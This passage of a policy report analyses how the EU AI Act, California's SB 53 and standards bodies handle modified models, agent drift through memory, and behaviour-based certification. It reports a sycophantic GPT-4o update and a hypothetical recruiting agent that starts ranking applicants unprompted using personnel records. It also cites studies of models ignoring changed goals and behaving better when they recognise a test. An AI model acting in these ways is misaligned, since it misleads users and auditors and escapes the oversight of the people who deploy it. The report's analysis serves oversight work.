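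Developers can fill part of the gap by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that they restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and require the customer to cover any fines its modifications cause. This is harder for open-source models, because they qualify for the Act's lighter rules only if the developer lets anyone modify them freely. The Commission does accept proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

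The main weakness in the Commission's defence is that its own *General FAQ* presents the compute threshold as a rule. In the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indication of that, so a modification below the one-third threshold could in principle qualify. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that reads this will not go on to check the guidelines. Neither text is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires.

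### Possible revisions

The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have replaced them. The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is still dated 18 July 2025. The AI Office has since published further answers to companies' questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the answers cover modified models and relate a company's duties to how much the model was modified and how much operational control the company has over the result.

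The substitute threshold for systemic-risk models depends on the 10^25 limit, which could change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the limit because tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to doing so. If it raised the limit to 10^26, the substitute threshold would also rise tenfold, to 3.3 × 10^25, and a customer who didn't know the original model's compute could do ten times as much training before crossing it.

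### When developers must update their risk reports

Developers of models with systemic risk can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral are among those that committed to it. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Code serves in their place but, unlike EN 18286, does not create a presumption of conformity.

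Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report before it releases a model. The report explains why the developer considers the systemic risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code gives several examples of such grounds:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its tools and access let it do) have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
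- Companies are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier evaluations were materially inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip a six-month update if the model has not changed in these respects, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

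These triggers are much closer to the experimental evidence than the one-third threshold is. They include propensities, which changed in Betley's experiment, and new tools, which require no training. The EU therefore holds the original developer to a test based on behaviour, while a company that modifies the same model can rely on a test based mainly on compute. This makes sense for a company with 20 employees, which can't afford the evaluations that OpenAI can. It makes less sense for a well-funded company that fine-tunes an advanced open-weight model and offers it to millions of people.

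The word "materially" still leaves room for judgement. The sycophantic update gave GPT-4o new propensities, but OpenAI seems to have considered it minor. The report also covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could have concluded that the flattery had little bearing on these risks. The Code would have given the company a reason to look again before release if it had recognised the change as material.

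### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The law counts later training towards this total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model, even though neither stage crosses the limit alone. Developers therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages. This matters more as they use a growing share of their compute after pre-training.

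A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

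SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The company sets its own threshold, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but the public can read it. A researcher can compare two developers' thresholds, or ask why a company published no report for an update that its criteria seem to cover. A company that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

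Publication will help only if the criteria are specific. A promise to publish a new report after "significant capability improvements" would not cover an update that made a model more manipulative without making it more capable. A developer could instead commit to publishing one whenever a model does worse on a fixed set of safety tests than the last reported version did. SB 53 allows either, and it has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for outside modifiers. It usually does not cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the company itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

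## AI agents whose behaviour shifts in use

The EU's compute threshold and California's SB 53 both concern changes that a developer makes to a model. But an AI agent can start to behave differently even when nobody has retrained the model, edited the prompt or released an update. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. It splits the goal into tasks, chooses tools such as email or a database, acts, checks the result and adjusts its plan. Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions.

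Suppose the retailer gives its office staff such an agent. In January, store managers use it to summarise CVs. One manager says she likes people who can start at once, and another says his last two graduates left within months. The agent stores both remarks. By March its summaries open with each applicant's start date and mention a degree as a possible drawback. In May a manager asks whom she should see first. The agent looks up how long earlier recruits stayed, ranks the applicants and stores a note that she found this useful. By September it ranks every batch of CVs without being asked, and most managers interview only the top three. The model, the prompt and the list of tools are the same as in January, but the memory has grown.

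*Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes hiring assistants that infer a recruiter's priorities from events across several sessions, for instance by working out which requirement the recruiter dropped after a candidate turned down an approach. It also raises the difficulty of keeping recorded observations separate from inferred preferences. An agent may store an observation, such as "his last two graduates left", or a guess, such as "he doesn't want graduates".

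Notes can also change as the agent condenses them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "semantic drift" when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries and loses detail each time. A preference might strengthen from "likes people who can start at once" to "prefers immediate starters" and then to "requires immediate availability", though no manager ever required it.

### Anticipated adaptation, retraining and emergent drift

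*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) sorts changes in an agent by how the AI Act's substantial-modification test applies to them. Suppose, for example, that a vendor sold the office agent as a recruitment assistant and assessed it as a high-risk system that summarises CVs for managers, who then judge the CVs themselves.

Anticipated adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented list, retrieving documents and learning within a session. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, and assessed its risks in the conformity assessment. For example, the agent stays within what the provider assessed when it opens a manager's calendar to find a free hour, or learns during a conversation that she wants bullet points.

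Learning that updates the model's weights after release may count as a substantial modification. For example, the vendor might fine-tune the model every night on the summaries that managers had accepted. Any resulting change in behaviour could require a new assessment if the vendor had not foreseen and tested the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the Act's exception for pre-determined changes might apply.

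Emergent drift is the hardest case. According to Nannini and colleagues, it includes unanticipated patterns of tool use, memory that builds up across sessions and changes what the agent does, and combinations of tools that take the agent beyond its documented uses. The office agent shows all three, because it used old personnel records and its own notes to turn a summary into a ranking.

The ranking is probably a substantial modification. The memory is part of the AI system, so its growth is arguably a change to that system, unlike drift caused by new kinds of applicants. The vendor did not foresee the ranking, and it affects compliance because the assessment contains no evidence on whether the agent ranks people with career breaks fairly. It is less clear that the intended purpose has changed, since the vendor's documents still describe summaries.

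It is much harder to establish when the modification happened and who made it. An inspector could date it to the note the agent stored in May or to its first unprompted ranking. The managers caused the change by talking to the agent, so on a literal reading the retailer might have become the provider without anyone making a decision. Nannini and colleagues trace the difficulty to EU product law, whose test for modified software suits separate events such as a firmware update, whereas an agent changes continuously without being supplied again. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

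The categories overlap more than they first appear to, because the legal test is whether the provider foresaw a change, regardless of whether the change is in the weights or in a file of notes. If a vendor limited the agent's memory to matters of format, tested the agent with a full memory and documented the result, the growth of the memory would count as anticipated adaptation.

### Telling drift from chance

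An agent's results on the same task can vary even when nothing about the agent has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, which covered general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose greatly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

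More recent models have the same problem. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 50 long professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. They tested the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds with the same configuration. Its results were unstable on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 of those tasks in the other. They treat the gap as a sign that five runs are too few. The hosted model might also have changed between the rounds, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

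The main technical claim in *AI Agents Under EU Law* responds to this problem. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must treat an agent's state while running as "versioned architecture", recording which tools the agent had, what its memory contained and which policies governed its actions, in a form that lets someone replay a decision. Without such records, they argue, drift cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation, and substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design".

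Suppose a rejected applicant with a career break complains in September, and the vendor has kept a copy of the agent's memory from January. An investigator could ask the agent to rank the same batch of CVs 20 times with each memory. Suppose the applicant makes the top three in 14 runs with January's memory but only 5 with September's. If the memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred, so the memory is very probably responsible. A single run with each memory would have shown almost nothing, because even a perfect copy of the agent may answer the same request differently each time. A replay therefore has to restore the agent's state and repeat the request many times.

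Researchers are already automating such comparisons. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses pairs of runs to estimate the effect of one memory. It first checks whether the agent's next action differs in its tool, settings or structure of steps. It then checks whether the difference affects security or task success, since an agent may reach an equally good result in a different way.

The claim about versioned records is somewhat too strong. If the vendor sent the live agent the same test CVs 20 times every month, it could detect a shift in the rankings without saved copies of the agent's earlier memory, much as outsiders can detect changes in a hosted model. It would not know the cause, though, and the tests might leave notes in the memory. Each manager's agent may also have a different memory, so tests on the vendor's clean copy would reveal nothing about the agent that rejected this applicant. In practice,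 the vendor needs the records to explain a particular decision.

Keeping these records seems feasible. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents that logs their actions and lets people reconstruct decisions afterwards. One instance was in operation on 19 days of a 23-day run. The paper calls the evidence limited, and a hiring agent would have to keep such records for much longer. The vendor would also need continued access to the same version of any rented model. Old copies of the memory would contain applicants' personal data, which the retailer may have a duty to delete.

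### How much agents drift

The clearest measurements are of how memory affects a single action. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 105 invented work scenarios, with five trials of each. They gave the models notes about a user's private life that were irrelevant to the task. One scenario tested whether an agent told that the user liked to skim novels would then choose a "quick" rather than a "comprehensive" check before merging a large product catalogue.

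Notes that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift made 38% to 83% of the important settings worse than they were with no memory, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The tests used real models, but these are worst-case figures because the researchers had used a language model to refine each scenario until it produced as much drift as possible. When they moved the notes to scenarios with different wording, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

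They also tested three widely used memory programs, which often removed the context of a remark and stored it as a general instruction. For the office agent, a manager's wish for Christmas temps who can start immediately could become a rule for hiring accountants.

Dabas and colleagues then scanned the descriptions of 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, but in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones. None of this shows how fast an agent's behaviour changes over months of ordinary use, because the notes were in place from the start.

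In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. They told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while messages from invented stakeholders urged the models to cut emissions instead. Drift was roughly the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. Over ten runs of 30 steps per model, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift.

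The result changed when newer models took over a run after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the experiments. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually adopted it. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

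These findings affect how an agent can be corrected. If the vendor replaced the office agent's model in October but kept its history, the new model might continue ranking. Restoring an old prompt may not be enough either. In a pilot experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that reverting an edited prompt barely reduced drift. Leftover memory could explain this, but so could the way drift was measured, and the pilot did not test reverting the prompt and clearing the memory together.

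The most dramatic figures come from a simulation. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures into a score from 0 to 1:

- The consistency of the agent's answers, reasoning and confidence counts for 30%.
- Its choice of tools, their order and their settings count for 25%.
- Coordination between agents counts for another 25%.
- The length of answers, new kinds of error and the rate of human intervention count for the remaining 20%.

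The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and an alarm sounds if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows. Detectable drift, defined here as a score below 0.85, appeared after a median of 73 interactions. In workflows that drifted badly, 50.6% of tasks succeeded, compared with 87.3% in stable ones, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These figures are projections from a model of how agents might behave, not observations of agents at work. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless call the study "empirical" and cite it as evidence that such degradation can be measured. Parts of the paper make this mistake easy, such as a limitations section that refers to observation windows of 18 months.

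One of the comparisons is also partly circular, because the rate of human intervention is a component of the index, so workflows with more interventions will tend to score lower. The index could still be useful for monitoring if someone tests it on real agents. The office agent's score would probably have fallen when it began regularly looking up personnel records. But the score would also fall if managers gave the agent different work, so a low score would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

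### Whether such an agent can lawfully be supplied

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves as it did when assessed. A provider that cannot detect changes in that behaviour cannot show this, and so fails the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

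The paper is wrong to call its conclusion "the current legal position", because the high-risk duties for recruitment do not start until December 2027. The exemption for systems supplied before then could also last a long time for agents. The office agent's memory can grow without any change of design, so its behaviour might drift for years while it stays exempt.

Once the duties apply, a provider could object that the Act allows for change, since its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes monitoring after sale as a continuous check on whether a system still meets the requirements and whether it has undergone a substantial modification. On this reading, a provider needs a monitoring system that will detect drift in its agent, but does not have to prove in advance that the agent will never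 drift. This seems right, but it is little help to a provider whose agent drifts in ways its monitoring cannot detect.

The logging rule in Article 12 supports both sides. It requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, which is close to what Nannini and colleagues want, but it requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider could argue that a record of each tool call and each new note is enough, without full copies of the memory that allow replay. That would be reasonable for an agent that only books interviews. But if an agent ranks applicants, an investigator would need to know which notes influenced the ranking, and a list of events might not show this.

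Nannini and colleagues note in a footnote that no methods have yet been published for demonstrating conformity for drift in systems of several interacting agents. If so, no provider of a high-risk multi-agent system could comply with the Act, however careful it was. Authorities may be reluctant to read the Act as a ban on a whole technology, and might accept the best available monitoring instead.

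Providers can also avoid much of the problem through design. The recruitment vendor could clear the memory after each vacancy, or let the agent store only preferences about format. It could use the software that connects the agent to its tools to block access to old personnel records, which is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. The agent would be less convenient but have fewer ways to drift. The conclusion is therefore convincing when narrowed to an argument against selling high-risk agents with open-ended memory and no way to inspect it.

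### Assistants with no assessed baseline

The example so far assumes that a vendor assessed the agent for recruitment. The retailer would more probably license a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and nobody would have done a conformity assessment. As CERRE points out, such an assistant has no assessed baseline, so there is nothing to compare the September agent with.

The question then is whether somebody has changed the assistant's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. CERRE considers a personnel department whose staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs. Some also ask it to compare skills, experience and degrees systematically. It is unclear at what point they are using the system for recruitment. A university has the same difficulty if its teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them by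 hand.

A low threshold would make many employers, schools and universities providers of high-risk systems, with duties designed for companies that develop AI. A high threshold would let the retailer's agent rank applicants for months without anyone assessing whether it does so fairly, and unfair ranking would harm applicants just as much even though the software began as a general assistant.

Agents make this harder because their behaviour may shift without anyone deciding to change it. In CERRE's example, the provider of a general assistant adds tools and planning, and the assistant then starts contributing to high-risk purposes by itself. CERRE finds the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. It asks the Commission for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation where the agent operates.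 It also asks for guidance on assistants that gradually take on high-risk work through the everyday habits of staff.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that the provider of a general agent platform either exclude high-risk uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design the platform for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. A contractual exclusion is easy to write, but a technical one is harder because a ranking is only text, and an agent that can summarise ten CVs can also rank them. The provider could block the agent from opening folders of job applications, but then managers would lose the summaries too.

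The retailer could create its own baseline by recording what the agent does in its first weeks, as Rath's index does, and looking for departures. This would reveal that the agent had started to rank people. But nobody would have assessed those first weeks, and the summaries might have been unfair from the beginning. A written list of permitted tasks would be more useful. If the list allowed summaries but not rankings, someone in the personnel department who checked a sample of the agent's answers against it each month would probably have noticed the change in May or June.

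### What standards bodies are doing

Neither the EU AI Act nor the draft European standards written for it define "agent", but they apply to agents as they do to other AI systems. Nannini and colleagues describe the drafts as they stood in early 2026. The draft on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is and how its behaviour adapts in use. Other drafts cover cybersecurity, human oversight and event logging. Together with the duty in draft EN 18286 to review unintended changes, these drafts could cover much of what happened to the office agent. But none that Nannini and colleagues describe contains a clear requirement for providers to keep versions of an agent's memory. At that time, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents, and its help desk called its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

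ISO and IEC are working on several related documents. An amendment to their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, should add definitions for agents. Draft guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes a system with clear limits that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. This assumption suits a tool that gives a manager one shortlist better than an agent that takes 40 steps to produce one. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessments, has no method for an agent that passes work to other agents, each of which may affect different people. Guidance on cybersecurity, ISO/IEC 27090, was close to publication in March 2026. None of the guidance documents creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

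In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on agents in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three parts: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

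The announcement does not mention memory, drift or the control of changes, but work on identity could help with them. If each agent has its own credentials rather than using a manager's, the retailer can tell from its logs that the agent, not the manager, opened the old personnel records in May.

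## Proposals to tie certification to measured behaviour

The retailer's office agent went from summarising CVs to ranking applicants without a release that an assessor could have examined. Four recent proposals would deal with such changes by measuring what a system does. Depending on the proposal, the result would decide whether a certificate still holds, whether the system must be reassessed, or whether users should be told about the change. None of the proposals includes a trial on a system in use, but two existing certification schemes repeat their tests every few days or months.

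### A failure rate with an expiry date

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes replacing the usual certificate with a claim about a failure rate, because a benchmark score describes how a model did on one test, while a legal duty applies to a whole system in use. The claim covers one exact configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. It also includes the expected mix of situations, the highest acceptable failure rate, a confidence level, an expiry date and a fallback, such as passing customers to a person. The operator would have to switch to the fallback if the claim expires, the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm.

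This would end arguments about which changes are substantial, because every change to the configuration would count. It would also give courts a clear standard, since an operator that kept its system running after the expiry date would have breached a duty stated in its own filing.

Suppose the retailer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of its refund assistant's answers are unacceptable. If the true rate were exactly 2%, each independent test case would have a 98% chance of passing, and n cases would all pass with probability 0.98^n. To bring this probability down to 5%, the retailer needs 149 cases (0.98^149 is about 0.049), all of which must pass. Allowing one failure raises the number to 236. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, with no failures allowed, raises it to 2,995.

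A test this short would often reject good systems. An assistant that fails 1% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 149 cases without a failure. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the retailer would need to run roughly 1,000 cases and allow up to 12 failures.

Suppose the retailer updates the assistant every day. Each version needs its own 149 cases, or about 54,000 a year. If a person takes ten minutes to judge an answer, each version requires about 25 hours of grading, which is more than three people can do in a working day. The retailer would also need fresh questions each time, and some bad versions would pass by chance, as with the FDA's patient monitor. If all 365 versions failed on exactly 2% of cases, about 18 would pass.

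deVadoss simulated this last problem with a system that came back for certification 24 times. In 30% of cases, on average, its failure rate was exactly at the limit and therefore unacceptable. With the same test each time, at least one unacceptable version got through in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the permitted error at every attempt reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A third method, which earns back some permitted error whenever a version passes, certified 92% of acceptable versions. It let at least one unacceptable version through in 34% of histories, because it controls only the share of certificates that are wrong.

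Companies might also try to game the test. The retailer could declare that nearly all its customers ask easy questions about deliveries and hardly any ask about faulty goods. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with real traffic and applying a penalty for the difference. In simulations of systems that should have failed, the chance of certification was 46% without a penalty and about 0.2% with a strong one.

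Some models behave better when they recognise a test. To keep this from affecting the result, an auditor would choose a random sample of real conversations in advance and keep the choice sealed until afterwards. In one simulation, a system failed 6% of the time, above the 5% limit, but recognised every ordinary test case and failed 60% less often on those. It got its certificate 74% of the time with ordinary tests and 0.2% of the time with sealed ones. However, the auditor can sample real conversations only once a version is live. If a version lasts one day, the retailer may replace it before anyone has finished grading its conversations.

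These figures all come from simulations that involved no language model. The proposal's main weakness, though, is its rule that any change ends the claim. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would end it just as replacing the model would, which would discourage companies from fixing faults. The office agent would lose its claim as soon as it stored a note, because memory is part of the configuration.

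The rule also misses changes outside the configuration, such as the retailer's new Portuguese customers. Monitoring has to catch those, and it detects large changes much better than small ones. When deVadoss raised a simulated failure rate from 2% to 20%, the alarm sounded after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the alarm sounded within 1,000 tasks in just 45% of runs.

A less demanding approach would keep the expiry date without repeating the whole test after every change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, combines scheduled reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to find faults, and reassessment after particular events. The retailer that updates daily could manage this more easily. But somebody would again have to decide which events require reassessment, a decision deVadoss's rule was meant to remove.

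### When an updated system is still the same system

Andrea Ferrario proposes a less strict test in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. The test adapts a philosophical account by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artefact by what it is for and how people expect it to work, rather than by its parts. Under this test, an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same trustworthiness requirements (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the same measured level against those requirements.

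The level combines all the measurements into a single grade, such as high, medium or low. Small changes within a grade do not matter, but a fall from high to medium would be a reason to reassess the system. A system would therefore usually count as the same system after a spelling correction.

Ferrario applies the test to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority (for example, being ten years older with a lower severity score). The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy remains stable, but clinicians find the explanations have become circular and no longer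 help them talk to patients' families. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

By Ferrario's test, the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for these changes and the measured level did not fall. Adding the fairness and explanation requirements changed the list, which is enough by itself. Ferrario adds that the retraining probably reflects a fall in the measured level, but this fits poorly with the example, in which accuracy is stable. The verdict still shows why a provider can't prove that a system is unchanged by citing one steady accuracy figure.

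It also gives a provider that wants to avoid reassessment a reason not to add a fairness requirement, because the system counts as new partly when the provider promises more. Planning such additions in advance would help, but Ferrario considers it unrealistic to anticipate every permissible change.

The same test can compare two copies of a system at one moment. Ferrario finds that the AI Act has no rule for this comparison. Medical device law recognises equivalence, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from one device to evaluate another if the two are similar enough. No such law covers stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools.

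In Ferrario's example, a vendor offers two facial recognition systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same, because passengers have to queue anyway. The vendor disagrees, citing its own index of "system operational adequacy". Under Ferrario's test, whether the systems are the same depends on whether speed is a requirement for both and, if so, whether their levels match.

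The gap matters more when something goes wrong. The triage system's provider has sold it to twelve healthcare institutions. If investigators find a fault at one hospital, they need to know whether the other eleven have the same system and must also stop using it. The fault may come from that hospital's own changes, or it may be in every copy. Ferrario would have auditors compare two copies' purpose, requirements and current measurements, then record which evidence applies to both and when to check again. This procedure would be useful even to an authority that rejected the philosophy behind it.

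The test requires some effort from providers, who have to define and measure every requirement in a form that others can compare. The harder problem is who decides how much each requirement counts. Suppose the triage system's accuracy rises from 88 to 92 points while its score for fairness between age groups falls from 90 to 80, and the top grade starts at 88. If the two count equally, the combined score falls from 89 to 86 and the system drops a grade. If accuracy counts for 80%, the combined score rises from 88.4 to 89.6, and the system keeps its grade and officially counts as the same system.

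Ferrario accepts that the weights are "context- and designer-dependent" and asks providers to declare and justify them. An authority could then object to a strange choice, but the provider would still choose first, probably knowing which weights suit its product. A minimum score for each requirement would prevent high accuracy from offsetting a serious loss of fairness, but it would also bring back some of the sensitivity to small changes that Ferrario wants to avoid.

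### Telling users about smaller changes

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for telling users about changes too small to reopen an assessment. It is based on how far each version has moved from the one the provider first deployed. The simplest measure adds up the sizes of the differences across all the requirements, counting gains and losses alike.

One proposal gives the example of a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer her to a specialist centre or keep monitoring her. After eight months, a firmware upgrade to the hospitals' scanners changes the incoming data, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its recommendations for borderline cases flip more often.

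In a hypothetical example, overall accuracy rises from 91.0% to 91.4%, false alarms fall from 8.0% to 7.5%, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 30% to 36%. The differences add up to 6.9 points, so if the threshold is five points, the provider has to tell the doctors. If nobody had measured transfers by age, the total would be 0.9 points and the provider would not have to tell them.

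Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice on the screen that doctors already use, warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ after the update. Doctors could tap it for details, and auditors would get a full record. The hospital would acknowledge the notice, which could matter if a patient is harmed. Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it keeps a patient who needed a transfer under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. Without a record of the notice, neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

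Comparing each update with the first deployed version catches small changes that add up. But once the total has passed five points, every later update triggers another notice, even if it changes nothing more. Doctors would soon ignore the notices, which is the kind of overload Ferrario and Hatherley want to prevent. A doctor who joined last month would also never have used the first version. The provider could reduce the overload by also measuring how much has changed since the last notice.

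### Ten small losses

CERRE proposes exempting routine updates. As a safeguard, it suggests checking periodically whether updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification have together become one.

Suppose a recruitment tool is 92% accurate when its vendor first assesses it. The vendor accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than one percentage point from the previous version, and each of ten monthly updates lowers it by half a point.

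| Version | Accuracy | Loss since previous version | Loss since first assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessed | 92.0% | None | None |
| Update 1 | 91.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 91.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 3 | 90.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 6 | 89.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Update 10 | 87.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

All ten updates pass the vendor's rule. A check after six months would show a loss of three points. If the tool handled 1,000 applications a month, it would have made about 105 extra mistakes by then. If the vendor had compared every version with the first, it would have blocked the third update.

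That comparison looks like a better solution than CERRE's, but it relies on measuring small losses accurately. For an 80% chance of detecting a half-point loss at the usual significance level, the vendor would need nearly 48,000 test cases for each version. It would need only about 590 to detect a five-point loss. An honest vendor could therefore miss each of the ten half-point losses and still easily detect the total if it compared the latest version with the first.

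Researchers who test new drugs call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it for medical AI. Accuracy regularly declined under approval rules with no guarantee about their error rate. Two rules with such a guarantee controlled the decline without blocking many useful updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. We can't assume this for a recruitment tool, because the applicants change with the job market.

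A periodic check can also find changes that would not show up in any accuracy figure. Someone who read a year's updates to the recruitment tool might notice that it had gained a chat window, then access to personnel records, then a button for comparing employees. Each addition might look minor, but together they suggest that the vendor is now selling a tool for deciding promotions.

CERRE acknowledges that the check would add to companies' compliance burden. It does not specify how often the check should happen, who should do it or how much accumulated change is too much. The vendor assesses its own tool, so it would probably do this check too. A yearly check by the company that approved all ten updates would be a weak safeguard unless the company had to publish the result or show it to an authority.

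### Certificates that need frequent renewal

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has both reviewed changes individually and checked services continuously. Under its older rules, a cloud company had to request approval 30 days before a significant change (Mondaq, *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) found that these requests delayed new technology across the government because a few overburdened agency teams had to review them. Since February 2026, FedRAMP has let companies notify it of such changes instead of requesting approval.

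FedRAMP's newer programme, 20x, goes further. The pilot rules in its *Persistent Validation and Assessment* require companies to run automated security checks at least every seven or three days, depending on the certification level. Every three months, companies must also repeat the checks that software can't do. An outside assessor examines whether this process works and covers the whole service, and can't rely on a screenshot or on the mere existence of a written procedure. If a company fails to track significant changes properly, FedRAMP may require it to repeat the full initial assessment.

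The second phase of the pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) authorised the first services on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April. It reports that companies no longer had to rush to finish paperwork before an audit, but that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. This is the programme's own account of a few months' work, and it contains no evidence on whether the services became more secure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP's final rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July, and existing certifications must follow in January 2027.

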